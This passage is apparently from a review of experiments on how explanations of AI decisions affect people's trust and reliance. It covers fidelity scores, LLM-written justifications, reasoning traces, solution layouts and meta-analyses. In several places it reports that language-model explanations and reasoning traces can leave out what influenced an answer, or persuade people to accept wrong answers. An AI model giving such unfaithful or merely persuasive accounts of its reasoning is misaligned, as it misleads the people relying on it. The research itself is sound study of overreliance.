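The model's accuracy affected trust most. Every version of a more accurate model scored at least as high on trust as every version of a less accurate one, and none of the explanations raised trust above its level without an explanation. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the middle model, where random words lowered trust. These participants had judged the tweets themselves, so they could notice the models' mistakes. A loan applicant can't do this, and an explanation may affect trust more when a person has nothing else to judge by.

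Random highlights never raised trust scores in the experiment, and deliberately false explanations from language models lowered trust in some conditions of *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024). These results don't support a concern raised in the thesis behind the experiment, Papenmeier's *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), that any explanation might increase trust. The thesis cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people granted a request about as readily for an empty reason as for a real one.

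Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often participants dropped a correct first judgement because the model disagreed. With the most accurate model, this happened on 36% of opportunities when people saw the influential words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw no explanation. Faithful explanations thus misled people more often than random ones, and the group without explanations was the least likely to accept the model's errors, even though it reported the most trust. Highlighting the words behind a wrong prediction may give people a plausible reason to accept it.

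These percentages are weak evidence because the best model made about one mistake per set of tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to be misled. The researchers also call the measure ambiguous. With the other two models, the type of explanation made little difference to this kind of error.

Random words are also easy to recognize as a fake explanation, since many of them have nothing to do with whether a tweet is offensive. The bail surrogates were much harder to detect because every rule was plausible. The tweet experiment tested only whether people notice nonsense, which is a different skill from noticing a believable falsehood.

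### Experts trust explanations that match what they know

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed people a fidelity score, so they didn't have to detect low fidelity themselves. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, decided whether to recommend image-recognition models that were all supposedly 97% accurate. Each model came with a fidelity score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), and a heat map purportedly showing the areas it had relied on. These areas either matched what an expert would look at or didn't. The researchers invented both the heat maps and the scores, which let them pair either kind of heat map with either kind of score.

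In one task, participants told two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays, and the doctors were the experts. In another, they told male monarch butterflies from female ones. The researchers taught this only to the students, which made them the experts. In a third task, the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from another species.

Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating changed on the X-ray task, next to how a careful expert might respond.

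| Comparison | Careful expert | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map matches rather than conflicts with medical knowledge, high fidelity | Much more trust | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| The same, low fidelity | No difference | +1.11 | 0 |
| High rather than low fidelity, heat map matches | More trust | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High rather than low fidelity, heat map conflicts | Less trust | +0.11 | +0.09 |

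The second row shows the doctors' mistake. A heat map with very low fidelity reveals almost nothing about the model, so it shouldn't matter whether the highlighted area is medically sensible. The doctors still rated the model much higher when it was. They may have paid some attention to fidelity when the heat map looked right (+0.82), but this difference wasn't significant after correction for 36 tests. Experts trusted a model more when its explanation agreed with what they knew in all eight comparisons across the three tasks, including those where the students were the experts.

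Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity instead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Fidelity had a significant effect in only one of four comparisons, the one with doctors judging butterflies. Neither quality had a clear effect on students judging X-rays. However, some students wrote that they used the score because they couldn't judge the highlighted area.

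The researchers also say that laypeople were correct to focus on fidelity, which is only partly right. A high fidelity score means that the explanation describes the model well, and an accurate description of a bad model is a reason to reject the model. Readers need the score to decide whether to take the explanation seriously, and then expertise to judge the model from it, but neither group managed both steps.

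Researchers can introduce the same confusion when they design explanations. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explained a neural network that recommends insulin doses. They made the explanation method penalise weights that conflicted with medical knowledge, and revised it until a panel of three specialists was satisfied. They then measured the "correctness" of explanations by asking specialists whether each item made medical sense.

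These penalties changed the explanation but not the network. If the network raised a dose for a medically absurd reason, the adjusted explanation could hide the fault a doctor would most want to see. Junior doctors chose doses more accurately with the system's help, but the improvement may have come from its recommendations rather than its explanations. Senior doctors became more confident, but their accuracy changed little.

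### Readers who infer more than an explanation states

People can also form false beliefs about a model when the explanation is accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of a model that predicted anonymous individuals' disease risk from measurements such as glucose and weight. The model was a decision tree for half the participants and a logistic regression for the other half. Both models were transparent and every explanation was faithful.

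For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, a chart of each input's overall importance shows that glucose matters most, but not whether raising it would increase the predicted risk. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Explanation | Right about what it settled | Right that it left something open |
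|---|---|---|
| Map of how two inputs change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of each input's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among three answers would score 33%, so on three of the four explanations people recognised the gap less often than chance. This may be partly because people are reluctant to give a non-answer in a quiz. "Impossible to infer" was correct for half of the statements, but people chose it for less than a quarter.

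The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the easiest explanations are the most misleading. The two easiest formats scored lowest on the gaps, but only counterfactuals were clearly better than the rest. The model itself was hard to understand, yet people overinterpreted it about as often as they did the easy formats.

People overinterpreted explanations of the decision tree more often than those of the logistic regression. Some assumed that the tree's first split used the most important input, a mistake Bell's participants also made. If the tree were a surrogate for a neural network, it wouldn't support their conclusion and might not match the network either.

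People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made these mistakes. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't on statements that the explanation settled, but less confident on statements it left open. The latter difference was clear for the importance chart and for the model itself.

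## Experiments with explanations written in ordinary language

A bank could also ask a language model to explain why it refused a loan. An explanation that the applicant's debts were high for their income would sound equally reasonable whether the bank's network had relied on the debts, the postcode or the place of birth. Explanations like this can therefore mislead people in the same way as the surrogate rules in the bail experiment, and they take much less work to produce.

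Language models give reasons with most of their answers, even when no one asks for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these reasons explanations, but note that they support the answer without necessarily describing how the model reached it. They can still be useful if they let the reader check the answer, like the path in Fok and Weld's maze. But a convincing reason may lead people to accept a wrong answer, and most of the experiments below test whether they can spot the error.

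These experiments compare sentences with answers given alone, highlighted words, probabilities and images. None compares sentences with rules, trees or programs, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did. Some of the sentences set out an argument step by step, which is the closest these experiments come to a symbolic explanation.

### Sentences against highlighted words

People like getting reasons in sentences. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 online shoppers to compare two explanations of why a system had classed a product review as genuine or fake. One explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier. The other was a short list of reasons written by ChatGPT. For one review, one reason was that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a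 son.

Each person compared the two explanations for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighted words much better) to +2 (sentences much better). The average rating for trust was +1.22, a large preference for sentences, and the averages for satisfaction and ease of understanding were similar.

This doesn't show that people trust an explanation more just because it is written in sentences. Before the comparison, the researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. They then instructed ChatGPT to give its reasons using the clues these people had mentioned, such as exaggerated praise or a lack of balance, and to make the explanation convincing and trustworthy. The sentences were therefore designed to agree with what readers already believed. The doctors in Han's experiment likewise preferred models whose explanations matched their knowledge.

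The clues weren't very reliable either. One interviewee had assumed that fake reviews were long and polished, and found out during the interview that this wasn't always true.

The comparison had other weaknesses. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the two explanations described different models. ChatGPT classified all the reviews correctly, so participants never had the chance to trust a wrong answer. Their ratings of trust also correlated almost perfectly with their ratings of ease of understanding (.97), so the questionnaire may have measured little more than which explanation they liked. Naveed and colleagues didn't measure fidelity or behaviour. They argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful to the model. That may be true, but we still don't know whether the extra trust was deserved.

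### Reasons that raise reliance on right and wrong answers

The advantage of sentences is much harder to find when researchers measure decisions instead of opinions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters of them also saw the model's reasons in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

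Accuracy was about the same in all four groups (p = .44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive wording to lower it. They had also expected such wording to make people follow the model more often, but the clearest increase in reliance over the bare prediction came from the neutral wording (p = .03). The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive wording, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious.

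People's accuracy did not rise, even though they followed a mostly accurate model more often. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

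GPT-4o is an old model. The researchers generated new explanations with more recent models and judged them similar enough to expect the same pattern, but didn't test them on people.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with factual questions. They gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They prepared the answers in advance using real systems, so they could control whether each one was right and whether it came with an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This reluctance could make over-reliance worse outside the laboratory, where a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to discover a mistake.

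### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's explanations helped a great deal on one task but not on another.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people chose which of eight pictures completed a grid of shapes. In the first of three studies, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a few sentences from a language model or a heat map. They could change their answer at each stage.

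People's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation (p = .010).

In the second study, 100 people were split into five groups of 20, and each person solved ten puzzles. One group had no AI help. The other four saw an AI's answers, which were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. One of these groups saw only the answers, while each of the other three also saw either a language model's explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the AI gave to each of the eight options.

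The third study used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which ask people to analyse a written argument. Eighty people each answered ten questions, again with an AI that was right on six. They saw the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation from a language model, an explanation from human experts, or probabilities. The table shows the results for the most relevant groups. The 57.0% accuracy is calculated from the two columns before it.

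| Task and support | Followed right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
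| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, people working alone scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them could be due to chance, so explanations had no clear benefit over the AI's answer alone. Error recovery looked much worse with explanations than with probabilities, but the overall difference among the groups wasn't significant (p = .055).

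That comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because the explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each group so that every group's AI was right 60% of the time. People may have corrected fewer errors with explanations because the puzzles that Claude got wrong were harder for humans too. Probabilities also show which answer the AI ranked second, and if that answer was often right, people could correct an error without solving the puzzle.

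On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations clearly led to the most accurate decisions. People who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, and the other three groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer. The explanations increased both error recovery and reliance on right answers, as supporters of explanations hope, but people still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The statistical evidence for better error recovery is uncertain because the paper prints the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake.

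Trust didn't differ significantly between kinds of support on either task. But on the LSAT questions, people made much more accurate decisions with the language model's explanations than with probabilities, a difference that a questionnaire about trust alone wouldn't have shown.

### Why explanations helped on one task

In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues made a broader claim. They described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make the decisions worse. The current version drops this phrase and concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. The change was sensible because the LSAT results contradict the broader claim, and the puzzle results don't establish that explanations made decisions worse.

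The earlier version also suggested that the results differed because a person who reads about a visual puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes and positions, whereas an LSAT question is already in words. Readers of the written maze paths in Vasconcelos's experiments had to do the same kind of translation. On this view, a symbolic explanation should help most when the problem consists of statements.

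The experiments can't confirm this, because more than the task changed. The LSAT explanations came from ChatGPT-5, a newer model than the one used for the puzzles. The prompt also asked it to comment on each of the four possible answers, and the researchers presented its output unedited. Readers could therefore compare the model's comments on its chosen answer with those on the others. If the model had chosen wrongly, its comment on the right answer might have revealed the mistake. The benefit may have come from seeing all the options discussed rather than from reading sentences about a verbal problem.

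Probabilities were less useful on the LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to its chosen answer whether it was right or wrong. DCNet's probabilities varied more. The researchers used them to calculate how accurate people would have been on the visual puzzles if they had accepted the AI's first choice whenever it led the second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept their own answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the same people achieved when they decided for themselves. Nobody used this rule in the experiment, but the calculation suggests that a readable rule about when to rely on a model may sometimes help more than an explanation of its answer.

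### Reasoning traces and "false trust"

In most of these studies, the explanation came with or after the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against reading traces this way. They cite experiments in which models reached right answers after nonsensical traces, and others in which traces left out things that had influenced the answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also tend to show users what looks like a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself.

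Kambhampati argued in 2021 that machines should explain themselves in terms that people share. Earlier systems were often reliable but hard to understand. Language models already appear to use shared terms and are easy to understand, but their explanations sound much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The experiment used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each of them saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

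- **Answer alone:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** everything the model wrote before its answer.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace that another model had shortened to fewer than 250 words.
- **One-sided justification:** an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by another model.
- **Both sides:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also written afterwards.

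Palod and his co-authors conclude that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them. They also say that traces, summaries and one-sided justifications can make wrong answers harder to detect. Their figures support only part of this. The table shows how often people accepted right answers, how often they accepted wrong ones, and the difference between the two rates. A larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

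| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

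The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If they saw only the answers, they would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, so false trust would be 47% (54 of 114). If they also saw a reasoning trace, they would accept 75 right and 54 wrong, and false trust would fall to 42% (54 of 129).

By this measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues reasonably attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation, but that also means the explanations gave them some help. The claim that explanations increased false trust is therefore wrong by the paper's own definition.

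The pattern was similar for how often people accepted wrong answers. Reasoning traces left this rate unchanged, summaries lowered it slightly, and only the one-sided justification raised it, by about four points. (Another table in the paper implies rates that differ from these by about one point at most.) Traces led people to accept more answers, but nearly all of the extra answers were right. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same percentage as people who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

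Of the two best conditions, the trace would better suit a student who mainly wants to avoid rejecting good answers, and arguments on both sides would better suit someone for whom a wrong answer is dangerous.

All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, a difference between two groups in the share of wrong answers accepted would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The seven-point advantage of showing both sides over the answer alone could easily be chance, and so could the four-point disadvantage of the one-sided justification. The increase in right answers accepted with traces is larger, but the evidence for it is still only borderline, because each person judged several answers and one unusually trusting person could affect several of them.

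### Which explanations seemed to reveal the model's reasoning

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the model that wrote the justifications had seen only the problem and the answer, so it couldn't have known how DeepSeek R1 had reached that answer. A reasoning trace is at least a record of that process, though it may be an unreliable one.

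The helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to how accurately people judged the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning even though people dislike it. If so, editing a trace to read more smoothly could remove that warning.

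The arguments for and against the AI's answers weren't always very informative. In one of the paper's examples, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't show that the AI had made any of them, so readers had a reason to be careful but no particular step to check.

### How the steps are laid out

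Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning makes it easier for readers to find a faulty step. Fifty participants saw solutions by the language model GPT-5 to arithmetic, factual or logic problems, in six layouts. Three of these were an answer without worked steps, a plain series of steps, and a series whose answer had won a vote among several attempts. The other three had more structure: a plan followed by its execution, a list of smaller problems solved in order, and a general template applied to the case.

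The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six layouts, so a wrong final answer couldn't make one layout look worse than another. They inserted a single mistake into some solutions, such as a false premise or a wrong sum. Participants had to say whether a solution contained a mistake and, if so, at which step. Reporting a mistake in a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

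| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms | Mistakes located | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Winner of a vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

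More people preferred the explicit plan than any other layout, but people were much better at locating mistakes in plain steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that more structure can make a solution look easier to check without making it easier.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this conclusion than for others. The plan's lead in popularity was negligible, at 13 people to 11. The false-alarm rates probably also reflect only a few false alarms, since 2 and 5 out of 26 would give 7.7% and 19.2%. The gap in locating mistakes, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much larger and is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only about 20 answers for each layout.

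Structure didn't always make mistakes harder to find. People found 90.5% of them when the solution was divided into smaller problems, almost as many as with plain steps. Some of the differences between layouts may come from how obvious the mistakes were, since the layouts contained different ones. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted mistakes only into the smaller-problems and template layouts, because they could edit these cleanly.

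Besides stating a preference, people said that they would rely most on plain steps and found them the easiest to understand. Those two opinions agreed with their performance, unlike in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment. Researchers may therefore need to ask separately about preference and reliance.

The experiment also tested whether people could see how a solution was organised. They often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer, whatever the layout. With the template, which was meant to make the structure explicit, 64% of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, compared with 58% for plain steps. Dividing a solution into labelled parts evidently doesn't show readers which parts the answer depends on.

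None of the six layouts was strictly symbolic. The paper's survey of methods includes Program of Thoughts, in which a language model writes its reasoning as program code and a computer runs it, but the experiment did not test it. Such code would have an advantage over ordinary sentences because it would actually produce the answer, though readers would still have to check that it solved the right problem. It is unknown whether people would find mistakes more easily in code than in plain steps, and this probably depends on whether they can program.

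### Explanations that give readers something to check

Adding sources to an answer can also help people notice mistakes. In their experiment with the fictional model Theta, Kim and colleagues added clickable sources to some answers. People who saw sources were more likely to accept right answers, though explanations increased acceptance more. Unlike explanations, sources also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A source lets the reader check a claim against something the model didn't write, which is the kind of help Fok and Weld recommend.

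Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. An invented example is "Paris has hosted three Summer Olympics and Tokyo has hosted two, so Paris hasn't hosted more than Tokyo." People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Before the main experiment, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT also treated contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

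The evidence about contradictions is weaker than the evidence about sources. The researchers decided which answers came with sources, but they used contradictions that real systems had happened to produce, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Still, the result suggests that visible flaws in an explanation can protect people from trusting a wrong answer. That protection will shrink if newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes.

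Readers can also compare a written explanation with an image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The participants had training in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. The AI's suggestion came alone, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, with a written explanation, or with both.

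People relied too much on the AI when they saw only the written explanation. Adding the heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. One plausible reason is that readers learned from the text what the AI had supposedly found, saw on the map where to look for it, and could then notice if the two didn't match.

The AI chose a finding first and then wrote a kind of one-sided justification for it, in a style it had learned from real radiology reports. Readers may have trusted the text partly because it sounded like something a colleague would write.

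Kayser and colleagues also had three experienced radiologists rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. A statement can be true of the X-ray without having influenced the AI, so these ratings don't measure fidelity. Explanations with many errors led people to reject correct advice, and medically correct explanations led them to accept incorrect advice. For example, an AI might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but name the wrong disease.

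Checking each statement in such an explanation wouldn't expose the mistake, because it lies in the step from the observations to the diagnosis. A rule would have to state that step, for example "if the shadow has these features, diagnose this disease", and a doctor could object to it. The experiment didn't include rules, so it doesn't show whether doctors would notice the mistake in one.

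## What reviews and pooled results show

Researchers have built many more symbolic explanations than they have tested on people. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 papers dating from January 2017 to June 2025 and call studies with human subjects scarce among them. They give no count in their main text, but their examples are consistent with this: they summarise the evidence for 37 applications, in areas from medicine to robotics, and none of the summaries mentions a test on people. Some instead give judgements about the explanations themselves, such as that one system's output is human-readable or that another's is suited to audits.

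Even so, they conclude that gains in trust, safety and compliance outweigh a slight loss of performance. The papers they reviewed can't establish that trust increases. Elsewhere they are more careful, warning that symbolic form alone doesn't make an explanation understandable. They cite a 2021 review by Kliegr and colleagues of twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people read rules, such as a tendency to favour rules that confirm existing beliefs.

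The review also found that developers are increasingly making symbols part of the model's own computation. From 2020 to 2022, 46 of the papers did this, and from 2023 to mid-2025, 69 did. Over the same periods, the number of papers that extracted a symbolic explanation from a finished network went from 37 to 35. This shift is roughly in the direction Rudin recommends, though a network with some symbolic parts may still be too complicated to read.

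### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments into one estimate. Since the experiments use different tasks, the analyst first converts each result to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

$$g \approx \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}$$

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> is the average score with explanations, *M*<sub>0</sub> is the average without them, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. (Analysts also shrink the result slightly when an experiment is small.)

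*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) tested the Anchor rules of Ribeiro and colleagues in one of its experiments. People predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 63.9% of the time with an AI's prediction alone and 60.0% with the prediction and a rule. Accuracy was therefore 3.9 percentage points lower with the rule, an effect of −0.55 standard deviations (−3.9/7.04).

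The analyst then averages the effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

The term *v<sub>i</sub>* is the uncertainty due to chance in experiment *i*, which is smaller when more people take part. The term τ² measures how much the true effects differ from one experiment to another. A large τ² makes the weights more equal, because even a huge experiment then provides little evidence about other tasks.

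The result comes with a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, and a prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. The prediction interval matters more to a bank that wants to know how explanations would affect its own staff.

### Explanations add little to the accuracy of decisions

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues began with 393 articles and found nine with the data they needed (*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), includes 27. Both measure how often people classify cases correctly, for example when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and separate the effect of explanations from the effect of having AI help.

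| Comparison | Nine articles (2022) | 27 articles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), 11 comparisons | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), 68 comparisons |
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), 33 comparisons | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), 38 comparisons |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Most of the benefit in the second row comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. In the first row, people had that advice with or without explanations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in a hundred.

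Even this small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval just included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). A standard test showed no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

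The effects also varied widely around the average. In the 2022 analysis, the prediction interval for adding explanations ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could plausibly help or harm in a new setting. The type of data may be one reason. Compared with people who had no AI, people with an AI and explanations did much better on text (0.72) but no better on tables of data (0.01). Most of the cases that rules and trees describe are tables of data, such as loan applications. But the result for tables comes from only two articles, and it reflects the quality of the AI's advice as well as the explanations.

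Explanations can change behaviour even when their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues read the nine articles individually and found evidence that explanations made people accept more advice, but only one article reported that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting more advice indiscriminately helps only if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the person. Suppose a loan officer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an explanation persuades the officer to switch on 20 of them, chosen without regard to who is right. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, the officer gains 16 correct decisions and loses 4. If it is right in 55%, the officer gains 11 and loses 9, and an experiment would probably not detect a net gain of 2.

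### Rules are hard to find in the averages

Neither meta-analysis gives a separate result for symbolic explanations. Schemmer and colleagues had too few studies to divide them by method. Haag compared methods but searched for weights, examples and counterfactuals, and the only search term for a rule-based method was "anchor". The search could easily have missed experiments on decision trees, rule lists or programs.

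| Kind of explanation | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals, including anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the effect of weights is clearly above zero, but that may be because its estimate is the most precise. The three kinds don't differ significantly from one another (p = .49). The last group combines anchors and counterfactuals, which Haag describes as logical opposites but groups together because people interpret them for similar purposes. If one helped and the other did harm, the average could hide both effects.

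The 2022 data contain three comparisons of rule-based explanations with an AI's advice alone. In two, Alufaisan's team tested anchors on predictions of reoffending and income. In the third, by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021), people chose insulin doses for a diabetic patient.

| Task and explanation | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, anchor rules | −0.55 | −0.95 to −0.15 |
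| Income, anchor rules | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.68 |
| Insulin, rules | 0.59 | −0.29 to 1.46 |
| Insulin, similar examples | 1.36 | 0.40 to 2.32 |

Pooling the three results for rules alone in the same way gives an effect of about 0.05, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. These three comparisons, from two articles, can't show whether rules help, let alone whether they help more than weights or examples.

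Some of the individual figures may also look more certain than they are. The intervals for reoffending and for insulin with examples exclude zero, but Alufaisan and Marusich report no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect, and van der Waa's team found no significant difference in performance. Many articles didn't report standard deviations, so Schemmer and colleagues read them off graphs. If some of those readings were too low, the effects would look too large and too certain. The 2026 analysis reuses some of their figures, so it may contain the same errors, and the two analyses are not independent evidence.

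There is no pooled comparison of transparent models with black boxes. Haag found that most of the experiments used post-hoc methods, which add explanations after a model is built, and suggests comparing these with transparent models once enough studies exist. Most of the pooled evidence therefore concerns explanations added afterwards, although developers have moved towards building symbols into their models.

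### Explainability and reported trust

In a third meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) examined trust instead of accuracy. They combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant, moderate correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much users trust it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main influence on it.

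This is the most favourable pooled result for the idea that explanations build trust, but it concerns explainability in general, not rules or trees. A correlation like this can also arise without the explanations causing the trust. In Silva's experiment, for instance, people who rated an explanation highly tended to trust the robot more, but no kind of explanation clearly raised average trust.

The result on trust and the results on accuracy come from different sets of studies, so they can't show how both changed in any one group of people. But they are consistent with explanations making people trust an AI moderately more while hardly improving their decisions, in which case some of the extra trust would be undeserved. Atf and Lewis argue for making systems worthy of trust over time instead of aiming for immediate trust.

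### When questionnaires and decisions disagree

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) reported one of the few results in which people trusted rules more. Their participants judged from pictures of meals whether the fat content was above a certain level. According to the 2022 meta-analysis, people were right 46.5% of the time alone, 68% with an AI's suggestions and 74% with suggestions and explanations. Some explanations were inductive (they gave similar examples) and others were deductive (they gave a rule). Schemmer and colleagues' summary says that people preferred and trusted the rules more, but were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they were given examples.

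In this experiment, people trusted the rules more than the examples, but the rules protected them less against wrong advice. A team that had used only a questionnaire would have recommended the rules and missed this problem. This is a single experiment on a single task, and it compared rules with examples, not with weights.

Buçinca's team also criticised proxy tasks, which stand in for real decisions. Much of the evidence in favour of trees comes from one such task, forward simulation, in which people predict an AI's answers. Someone may be able to predict every answer without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Haag excluded experiments of this kind, so the pooled results measure something else and don't contradict the finding that people can follow a tree well.

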